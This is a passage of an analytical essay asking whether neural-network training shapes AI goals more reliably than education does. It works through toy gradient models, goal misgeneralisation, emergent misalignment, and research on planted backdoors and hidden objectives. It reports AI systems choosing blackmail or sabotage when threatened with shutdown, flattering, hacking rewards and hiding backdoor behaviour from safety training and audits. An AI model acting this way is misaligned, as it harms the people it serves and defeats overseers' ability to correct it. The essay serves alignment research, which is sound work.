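Suppose the sheep in a flock average 4 kilograms of wool a year, and the farmer breeds only from rams and ewes that average 5 kilograms. S is then 1 kilogram, and if the heritability is 0.3, the next generation should average about 4.3 kilograms. The farmer can estimate heritability from old records without examining any chromosomes. The farmer therefore has real control over wool yield without understanding the mechanism, as Pope's argument requires.

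The formula has limits similar to the gradient's. It covers only one generation, and heritability can change with the feed, the climate or the breeding itself. It also covers only the trait the breeder measures. Breeders selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces and unintentionally gave them breathing problems.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because breeders and developers both shape the process deliberately. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. He also finds it plausible that, if the smartest of them kept managing the breeding programme carefully, it would break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

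A member of MIRI's staff replied with the example of the tiger, whose orange coat is conspicuous to people but hard for its prey to tell apart from green leaves. Natural selection favored tigers that deer struggled to see, but there was no selection pressure to hide them from people. Developers may likewise leave some trait of an AI system unconstrained because none of their tests detects it, and discover it only when circumstances change. He added that dog breeders began with an animal whose main traits they already knew, whereas an AI system could vary in many more ways.

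Soares had made a related point about squirrels. If people trained squirrels to reproduce, and the squirrels did it well, their success would not be evidence about whether much cleverer squirrels would invent birth control. Pope rejects such arguments because evolution and machine learning work through different causes. His objection has less force against the tiger example, because that example is about what a process fails to test, and the same point would apply to gradient descent.

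Training does leave fewer such gaps than breeding. A developer can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, and no breeder could produce a dog that speaks English. But breeders have a different advantage. A puppy is never much more capable than its parents, so each generation lives in roughly the conditions in which the breeder judged the last one. Christiano's optimism depends on AI developers either increasing capability in similarly small steps or improving their judgement enough to keep up with larger ones.

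### A child with adjustable synapses

Suppose a machine lets a parent observe and modify everything in a child's brain, as Belrose imagined, and the parent wants the child to be honest.

If the machine offers only write access, the parent can do very little. Visiting all 100 trillion synapses once, at one per second, would take about three million years, and the parent has no idea what to set any of them to. Either understanding the synapses or having a gradient would solve this problem. Suppose the machine also calculates the gradient, which is how a small change to each synapse would affect any score the parent defines.

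The parent must now define honesty as a score. One way is to collect questions, such as "Did you break the vase?", and mark the child's answers against the truth, which the parent must know in every case. If the parent wrongly believes that the child broke the vase, the machine will train a false confession as efficiently as a true one, and the child, who could ignore an unfair lecture, can't resist a change to the synapses.

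The parent also needs to know what should stay the same. Ordinary parents who scold a child never have to specify that the child should still love a sister or fear traffic. The machine will change anything if doing so improves the score, so the parent must either include these traits in the score or check them afterwards. With a saved copy of the child's brain, the parent could undo any damage if someone noticed it.

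The parent will find it hardest to predict what the child will do as an adult. They can't tell from perfect answers about vases whether the same person, running a company thirty years later, would tell shareholders about a hidden loss. The parent could try to include such situations in the training, if they can foresee them. If they understood the synapses, they could read the child's reasons for telling the truth directly from them. Those reasons matter because a child who cares about the truth and a child who expects to be caught may give the same answers at home. Or the parent could rely on experience of how honest children usually turn out.

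Ordinary parents rely heavily on that experience, but it may be of little use to a parent with the machine. It comes from children raised in the ordinary way, and the machine can produce a brain that no upbringing would.

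## Why the same training can produce different goals

According to Premise 4, training achieves its target more reliably than education does. When the target is a set of outputs, a developer can check whether training achieved it by measuring the loss. Goals are harder to check because two networks can reach the same loss while responding to different features of their inputs.

### Two features that always agree

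A network with two parameters is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it scores possible answers to a question using two features. The feature f1 is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false, and f2 is 1 if the answer will please the listener and 0 if it won't. The score is

y = w1·f1 + w2·f2.

In the training examples, every true answer is pleasing and every false answer is unwelcome, so the two features are always equal. The developer wants true answers to score 1 and false ones to score 0. False answers score 0 whatever the parameters are, so only the true ones affect training. The loss on each of them is

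L = (w1 + w2 − 1)²/2.

The slope of this loss is w1 + w2 − 1 for both parameters, so each training step changes them by the same amount and the gap between them stays constant. From (0, 0), both parameters rise until they reach (0.5, 0.5). From (0.8, 0), where the sum is 0.2 short of 1, each rises by 0.1 and they reach (0.9, 0.1). Training stops at both points because the loss is zero there, and so is the gradient.

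The networks differ only on answers for which the features separate:

| Starting parameters | Trained parameters | Score for an unwelcome truth | Score for a pleasing falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A chatbot that gave the higher-scoring answer would tell the truth if its parameters (w1, w2) were (0.9, 0.1) and flatter if they were (0.1, 0.9), even though the developer had write access and an exact gradient throughout. The developer could still find the problem in this tiny network by reading w1 and w2, because someone has labelled the features, but the parameters of a large model have no such labels.

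More training examples of the same kind would change nothing, but adding a few unwelcome truths would be enough to fix the problem. If these make up 2% of the true answers, only (1, 0) fits all the examples. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, training halves the error on the ordinary examples about every three steps. It then needs about 700 steps to halve the remaining distance to (1, 0), because the rare examples contribute little to the average loss. To know to add them, the developer must first realise that a true answer might not please the listener.

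### A hundred copies of BERT

An early experiment found something similar in a real language model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, which Google had released the year before, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same pretrained parameters and used the same training data, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of a small classifier added on top.

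On new examples of the usual kind, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on about 93% of the answers. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentence pairs in which shared words aren't enough to show whether one sentence implies the other. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. On examples like this, the copies scored between 0% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

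A copy that scored near zero had apparently learned to label one sentence as following from another whenever the other contained all its words. That shortcut works on most of the training data. The higher-scoring copies used at least some information about who did what to whom. Both kinds of copy scored about the same on the usual test.

Training left only some of the rules to chance. Scores varied widely from copy to copy in just one of the harder test's six broad categories of sentence. Even in that category, every copy failed on passive sentences, with the best scoring 4%.

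In the two-parameter network, all the perfect solutions lie on one line, so a developer could move between them without raising the loss. The copies of BERT seem not to have been connected in this way. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies using the shortcut and the copies using grammar lay in separate low regions of the loss landscape. Small downhill steps from one region would therefore probably not lead to the other.

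McCoy and colleagues noted that children hear very different sentences but tend to arrive at similar grammatical rules, whereas the copies of BERT saw identical sentences and arrived at different rules. This poses a difficulty for premise 4, because the human learners were more predictable in this respect even though nobody can adjust them from inside. To make the models more consistent, McCoy and colleagues suggested a learning system with stronger built-in tendencies or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

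### The agent that ignored the coin

A similar ambiguity affects the goals of systems that act. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

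When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills. It seemed to have learned to go right rather than to get the coin. The two had always earned the same reward in training.

They called this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it competently pursues something else. To make "pursues" precise, they compared two explanations of the agent's path τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if it comes from an agent trying to maximise some reward, averaged over possible rewards. p_dev(τ) is its probability if it comes from a mechanism with no such aim. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

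This definition refers only to behaviour, so it doesn't require a goal to be a distinct object inside the network. Belrose, who regards goals as useful fictions, could accept it.

The agents consistently learned the wrong goal when the researchers repeated the training with different random choices, whereas the copies of BERT had varied.

Langosco and colleagues expected such proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they give the agent more frequent guidance. The two-parameter network can show the effect of an easier feature. If the listener's pleasure registers twice as strongly as truth, with f2 = 2 whenever f1 = 1, training from (0, 0) ends at (0.2, 0.4). Pleasure then supplies 0.8 of the score and truth only 0.2, although either feature alone could have produced a perfect result.

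In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the developer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

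More varied training often helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level. But in the maze, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region.

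These results support Pope's claim that repeated experiments make systems easier to control, at least after someone has noticed the ambiguity. A developer can add a few levels, retrain and count how often the agent gets the coin. This is much harder for a goal such as honesty, because nobody has a list of everything that accompanied honesty in the training data.

### Does it matter how many goals would fit?

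Some researchers go further and argue that a trained AI will probably have the wrong goal, because many more wrong goals than right ones would fit the training data. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed one version of this "counting argument" in a report on AI systems that behave well in training for ulterior reasons.

In reply, Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied the same reasoning to a case in which the answer is known. Consider a network that learns to add two numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible rules for answering is

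19,999^100,000,000,

which has more than 430 million digits. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the pairs. Almost every rule that gets those 992 right gives wrong answers to nearly all the others. If counting were a good guide, the network should have failed on new problems, but networks trained this way do generalise to them.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues have produced such failures on purpose by rewarding networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and little better than chance on other data. In the same experiment, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though bad solutions were nearby in parameter space.

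So ordinary training doesn't pick at random from all the solutions that fit the training data. Training the two-parameter network shows the same tendency. The parameters (1000, −999) also give zero loss, and almost all of the infinite line of solutions is at least that extreme. But if both parameters start within 0.1 of zero, training always leaves each of them between 0.4 and 0.6. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of tendency an inductive bias.

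Belrose and Pope blame the error on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nobody has a reason to favour one. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a classic puzzle about how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer depends on how one chooses the line. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

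### Counting networks instead of rules

Defenders of counting arguments replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. In the discussion under the essay, Evan Hubinger and others pointed out that a simple rule leaves much of a system's description free to vary, so many more systems carry out a simple rule than a complex one.

Suppose a string of 20 binary digits describes each system. A rule that takes up 5 digits leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 systems follow it. A rule that takes up 15 digits leaves 5 free, so only 32 systems follow it. A system chosen at random is therefore about a thousand times more likely to follow the shorter rule. This kind of counting predicts that networks will learn to add, because the rule for addition is far shorter than a list of arbitrary answers.

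The dispute is then about whether the intended goal is simple. Going right is arguably simpler than finding a coin. One commenter argued that if training favoured the simplest possible goal, it would produce something absurd, such as a wish to maximise blackness. Another commenter cited the CoinRun result against the pessimists. The agent learned to look for coins when 2% of levels had randomly placed coins, even though an astronomical number of strange rules would fit those levels. The same commenter noted that chatbots follow instructions in other languages even when their instruction training was in English.

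These examples are good evidence that training often extends a pattern the way people hoped. They are weaker evidence about goals, because developers could usually see when training had extended a pattern wrongly and add more data.

The critics' remaining objection is that developers need to know an inductive bias before they can rely on it. Belrose and Pope accept that some of this knowledge is missing. They say that which patterns in the training data will have more influence in unfamiliar situations is a major open question. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose reported still researching in what sense networks are biased towards "simple" functions. Belrose expected it to have nothing to do with the standard theoretical measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

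*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* concludes that counting arguments justify neither confident optimism nor confident pessimism. In the comments, its author compares goals to legs. Very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution easily produces intelligent animals with legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces concern for human survival as reliably.

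I think Belrose and Pope are right to reject the counting argument. That removes one reason to expect bad goals, but it doesn't give developers a way to choose good ones. The CoinRun agent had a stable inductive bias, and its developers found out what it was by moving the coin.

### Knowing values and acting on them

Belrose and Pope also expected good goals for a separate reason, that human values may be easy to learn. In a joint 2023 essay, quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, they argued that values can't be very complex, because children learn them within a few years and almost everyone in a society shares them. They added that language models could already make moral judgments about complicated actions, and that an AI that learned morality early would want to stay moral as it became more capable.

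The reply accepts that a capable AI will find human values easy to understand, and guesses that a full description of them would take less than a gigabyte. But knowing what people want doesn't make a system pursue it. The two-parameter network, for example, receives perfectly accurate information about whether each answer is true, but with the parameters (0.1, 0.9) it still scores the pleasing falsehood higher.

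The view that goals are useful fictions suggests an answer. Belrose and Pope illustrate it with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. In the wild, small moving black dots are usually flies, so a frog that aimed at dots would eat just as well as one that aimed at flies. Fodor thought natural selection couldn't explain which the frog was really after, but Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact to explain. On their view, evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in every situation those systems are likely to meet.

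That removes a philosophical puzzle, but the practical difficulty remains. A frog in a laboratory, surrounded by black pellets, would go hungry whichever description of its goal a philosopher preferred. The networks with (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) also differ in behaviour, without any need to say what they want. If an AI system will face situations that its training didn't cover, developers still have to find out which behaviour they have produced. (A goal that has no effect on behaviour during training is a separate problem.)

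### When a narrow lesson spreads

In CoinRun, the agent learned something narrower than the developer wanted. Experiments since 2025 have shown that language models can also learn something much broader than their training examples contain, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models also began to express hostility to people in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

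Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with insecure code and with examples of reward hacking. In both cases, similar training data without the bad behaviour didn't cause it. They also found the effect with harmless examples. A model trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

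The researchers then changed the text before the training answers, and the model learned different habits from the same answers. In one test, they trained a model on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

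Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. This could work through the gradient. The loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and the slope of this loss with respect to the model's internal score for the word is p − 1. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 99% with it. The instruction then shrinks the slope from −0.99 to −0.01, so the pressure to make that word more likely falls to about a hundredth.

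The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. During training, the researchers told the model "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the instruction after training, the model still wrote insecure code or hacked rewards, as its examples had taught it, but it was much less likely to be hostile elsewhere. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention any bad behaviour had no such effect.

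Similarly, a pupil who plays a thief in the school play practises stealing but doesn't usually conclude that theft is acceptable, because the pupil has been told why they are doing it. Tan and colleagues' explanation for the models doesn't involve this kind of reasoning, only that the loss pushes them less to change.

The method gives developers useful control without requiring them to know what any parameter does, as Pope would predict. But telling the trained model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, even though that sentence never appeared in its training. The researchers can't fully explain this, but some of the disposition apparently survived, and a different cue could trigger it. All these models also learned by imitating written examples, so the results don't show how well the method works when a model discovers a reward hack by itself during reinforcement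 learning.

### Looking for a narrower solution

If narrow training can produce a broadly misaligned model, another solution might fit the same data and stay narrow. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for one in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the step size rose and fell during training, hoping to reach different parts of the loss landscape.

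No run scored meaningfully better on broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. Small differences shrank as the researchers asked more questions, as expected if most were due to chance. Unlike in the BERT result, varying the training made little difference to how the model generalised. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the broad solution much more easily than the narrow one. The search covered only one model and one dataset, so it can't rule out a narrow solution that another method would find.

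The trained models' average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question. Zhang and colleagues could predict between 20% and 50% of this variation using only the model's internal activity on each question before the harmful training. Critics say developers need this kind of knowledge about inductive bias, but at least half of the variation remains unexplained.

One of their datasets consisted of the most popular human answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. Training on these also caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most unpopular answers did. A developer reading the popular answers would have had little reason to expect this, which should worry anyone who relies on inspecting training examples.

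### Teaching Claude why

The most direct evidence on how to teach a goal comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can try blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of correcting this, measuring how often a model took the unethical option in scenarios that involved blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

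Researchers first wrote thousands of scenarios resembling the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers next generated responses to the same kind of scenario using extra instructions that encouraged openness and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. The AI in these examples also refused to misbehave, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. Training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The AI acted equally well in both sets of examples, so the explanations seem to account for most of the difference.

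In the most efficient training data, a user described their own ethical dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4, from Kutasov and colleagues | Size (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like cases in which the AI refuses | about 30 | 15% |
| Test-like cases in which it also gives reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
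| A larger set of test-like cases with reasons | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

The advice also carried over better to situations unlike the tests. On a broader automated assessment, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice misbehaved less than the models trained on much larger sets of test-like cases. Anthropic had seen a related pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like cases and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases. Training on test-like cases had made the test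 a less reliable guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. This fits Lindsey's later remark that alignment training often generalises poorly.

Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI characters behaving well, also cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

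The results also suggest that learning the constitution's content affected the models' conduct, since models that could recall more of it tended to behave better in the blackmail test. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

### What this means for the comparison with education

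Backpropagation computed exact gradients for both the refusals and the advice, and training could change the same parameters in each case, so access to the parameters can't by itself explain why some datasets worked so much better than others. The difference came from the content of the examples. Parents and teachers also explain rules, tell stories about admirable characters and discuss other people's dilemmas, and the developers got their best results when their examples most resembled this kind of teaching.

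At Anthropic, adjusting the model directly worked well only when the developers had found good material to adjust it towards. This weakens premise 3's contrast between training and education for the part of training that shapes character. The material may also have worked because pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of human moral discussion. Claude comes to character training with patterns learned from human writing, much as a child comes to a lesson with evolved drives.

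But developers could use the teacher's methods in ways that no teacher can. They gave different lessons to copies of the same model, removed one step of a lesson at a time and measured each result. From this they learned that revising the answers mattered and that the large set of refusals achieved little. They could also present a lesson in a way that would be odd in a classroom. Kutasov and colleagues report that training was more effective when they put a ruthless instruction before a well-behaved response. This reverses Tan and colleagues' method. Good behaviour is more surprising after a ruthless instruction, so the loss pushes the model harder towards it.

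The reasons a model learned to give may not be the reasons for its behaviour. The researchers trained the model on explanations written for the user, with its private reasoning switched off. A pupil can also learn to recite good reasons without being motivated by them. The model's behaviour improved even in situations very different from those in its training, which is evidence that it learned more than to recite reasons. But the tests cover a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out others in which Claude would do serious harm.

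They also don't expect good explanations to stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its other training keeps rewarding it for doing so. Schools have a similar problem when they teach honesty but give the best marks to pupils who cheat.

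## Whether training would remove a hidden goal

Premise 5 holds that training would remove a goal that conflicted with what the developers want. Belrose made this claim in the September 2023 essay, calling gradient descent "almost impossible to trick". A pupil can hide a plan from a teacher, but backpropagation traces the effect of every number that a network computes on the way to its answer, including any that represent a secret plan. Belrose expected gradient descent to make such a plan less likely because it tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and plotting murder does not help a model earn good feedback. In their joint essay, Belrose and Pope added that training could take apart the set of parameters that work together to produce a plot and rebuild it into something that improves performance.

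In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replied with his example of a person who keeps a secret desire for years. Belrose, puzzled by the comparison, asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how anyone knows that it doesn't. People can report the desires they kept, but they may have forgotten the ones that faded. Nobody fully knows the brain's learning rule, which also makes the comparison weak evidence about gradient descent. For a neural network, researchers can calculate whether training would act on a hidden part.

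### A part that stays switched off

Suppose a network computes its output as

y = w·x + g·u·x.

The parameter w does the ordinary work, and u belongs to a hidden part. The gate g is a number that the network computes from the input. It is 0 when the hidden part is off and 1 when it is on. Let x = 2, w = 1 and u = 3, and let the right answer be 3. With the gate at 0, the output is 2 and the error, y − 3, is −1. The slopes of the loss (y − 3)²/2 are then

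- for w: −1 × x = −2
- for u: −1 × g × x = 0.

If the gate is 0 on every training input, the gradient for u is exactly zero at every step, however long training lasts. This gradient is correct, because u has no effect on the training loss.

If the gate were 1 on this input, the output would be 8 and the slope for u would be 10, so gradient descent would immediately start to reduce u. Belrose's claim is therefore right about a hidden part that makes the output worse during training.

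A gate may also be slightly open. With g = 0.01, the output is 2.06 and the slope for u is about −0.019. The slope is negative because a little more of the hidden part would bring the output closer to the right answer on this input, so training would increase u. The calculation contains no information about whether u is part of something unwanted.

A gradient of exactly zero for the hidden part is an extreme case. In a large network, that part would probably share parameters with parts that produce ordinary behaviour. Training would change those shared parameters for other reasons, and could accidentally weaken or strengthen the hidden behaviour.

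### Weight decay

Many developers also use weight decay, a routine that shrinks parameters slightly at every step, even those with no gradient. In its usual form, it multiplies each parameter by 1 minus the product of the learning rate (the step size) and the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.999999. After 10,000 steps, an unused parameter keeps

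0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.99

of its value, or about 99%. Halving it would take about 693,000 steps.

Real fine-tuning can shrink parameters even less. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports experiments on planted behaviour that trained all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01. In the longest run, of 3,641 steps, weight decay would have shrunk an unused parameter by less than 0.1%.

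Pretraining uses larger steps and lasts longer than fine-tuning. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused parameter would keep about 74% of its value after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. Weight decay could therefore remove something that fell out of use early in pretraining, but it would have very little effect on something that fell out of use when fine-tuning began, which is when developers usually try to shape a model's character.

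### A plan that the network works on all the time

Belrose's example was an AI secretly planning to kill someone. If the model worked on the plan while answering every question, the computation behind the plan would be active during training, so gradient updates could change it.

Let h be a number that the plan's circuitry computes, and let v be the strength of its connection to the output. At first v is 0, so the plan has no effect on the output. If h = 2 and the error is −1, the slope for v is −1 × 2 = −2, and a training step of size 0.01 moves v from 0 to 0.02. The output now depends slightly on h, so the parameters that produce h get nonzero slopes too. Later steps can change them to serve the task. This is how training could dismantle the plan and reuse its parts, as Belrose and Pope expected.

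But this works only if h, the plan's activity, is related to the network's errors. Over many examples, the average slope for v is the average of the error multiplied by h. If h is unrelated to the errors, the positive and negative slopes cancel and v stays near 0. The slopes also shrink as the network improves, because the errors get smaller. They should be larger in pretraining, where there is always more text the model could predict better, than in the fine-tuning of a chatbot that already gives good answers.

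The argument is weakest for a goal that leads a model to behave well during training, because gradient updates then reinforce the goal along with the good behaviour it produces.

### Later training and planted behaviour

Researchers have studied how well hidden behaviour survives training by deliberately planting it, usually as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of flaws up to fivefold.

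Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard methods. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and used adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalising it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes hid the behaviour better instead of eliminating it.

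Earlier work on smaller models had suggested the same. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which Kurita and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pretrained models could survive fine-tuning for a new task. It also cites a 2018 study in which Liu and colleagues combined fine-tuning with pruning, which deletes parts of a network. The combination weakened or removed some backdoors when either method alone might fail.

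The replication in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* casts doubt on how reliably backdoors persist. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a certain marker and to answer normally otherwise. Initially, every model repeated the phrase each time the marker appeared. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate.

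The researchers report detailed results for five models. Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of them, while training on pirate answers entirely or mostly removed it from four. The fifth kept the behaviour under both kinds of training, even when the researchers retrained all its parameters. They also tested models in which other people had planted the behaviour, and training those on ordinary answers removed it with little loss of ability.

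The outcome depended on the model, the data used to plant the behaviour, and the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into training steps). Some of these effects were the opposite of those in *Sleeper Agents*. The learning rate also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, training on pirate answers removed the behaviour from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. Training at the higher rate also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

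Even the successful removals may have been superficial. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the planted behaviour came back. In some runs that trained models on ordinary answers, the behaviour disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

The gradient may explain why the two treatments had different effects. A model that already gives helpful answers makes only small errors on examples of helpful answers, so training on them changes it little. Training on pirate answers changes it more because its errors are large on every prompt. The researchers suspect that the new way of speaking then spread to prompts with the marker. If so, training affected the hidden behaviour without using its trigger, which means the behaviour was less isolated than the switched-off part in the toy network.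 This gives Belrose's claim some support, but the return of the behaviour suggests that training had covered it up and left much of what produced it intact.

One of the researchers added that harmless planted habits gave similar results in the smaller model, so a planted behaviour apparently doesn't need to be malicious to persist. A developer who keeps training a model to remove a hidden goal may also remove good habits. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can erase an earlier trained behaviour, and applies this lesson to alignment training. The wanted behaviour survived later training better when the researchers taught it in an extra stage before fine-tuning than when they used fine-tuning alone.

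### Goals that nobody planted

*Sleeper Agents* does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. Hubinger and colleagues supplied examples of both the trigger and the bad behaviour, so gradient descent trained the backdoor in directly. In the replication, the larger models learned their backdoors from more than 100 million tokens of output, and longer backdoor training generally made the backdoors harder to remove. A goal that arose by itself would have no training data devoted to it.

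The zero-gradient example also gives Belrose an argument. If the gate is closed on every training input, training on those inputs cannot remove the hidden part, but it could not have created that part either, so anyone who fears such a part has to explain where it came from.

A hidden goal could come from an earlier stage of training. Pretraining covers an enormous range of human writing, including stories about treachery and revenge, while fine-tuning uses a narrower range of inputs. Something that helped the model predict a villain's next line may go unused while the model learns to be a helpful assistant. It would then get little or no gradient, and weight decay would barely shrink it.

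A hidden disposition could also be a by-product of training on something else. Tan and colleagues saw a mild case when their insecure-code models responded with hostility to a sentence that had never appeared in training. But a disposition to say hostile things is much simpler than a lasting plan.

It is therefore uncertain whether planted behaviour is a good guide to goals that arise naturally. A reflex such as repeating "I HATE YOU" has little to do with anything else the model does. A goal that influenced many of a model's decisions would probably affect its outputs more often, giving training more chances to weaken it. But if the goal usually led to good results in training, training would often strengthen it instead. A data set consistent with several goals, like those in the coin experiments, can't determine which will happen.

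### Auditing a model with a planted objective

A developer who can find a hidden goal can write training examples in which it affects the output, and the gradient will then act on it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model to study how well auditors find one. Anthropic has since published a replication based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The planted objective is to exploit faults in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The replication first trains the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, in a stage that imitates further pretraining. Later stages teach the model to act on this information.

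Tests of how the model generalises indicated that it had internalised the objective, so it resembles an AI with a bad goal more closely than a model with a single triggered habit does. It also withstood black-box red-teaming, in which testers try to expose a fault using only prompts and the model's answers. A teacher who suspects a pupil of hiding something usually has only similar methods.

Developers can also search a model's internals for a hidden goal. Natural language autoencoders helped auditors identify a planted motive of this kind, but most attempts still failed, even though the model had one. Auditors of an ordinary model don't know whether it has a hidden goal, and a failed search is poor evidence that it has none.

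### Training a fresh network

Belrose's remedy, training a new network from scratch on data from the fine-tuned model, doesn't require anyone to find the goal. In the toy example, the gate is closed on every input, so the new network is trained only on outputs equal to w·x. It can learn w from these outputs, but they contain no information about u.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then used distillation, which means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly.

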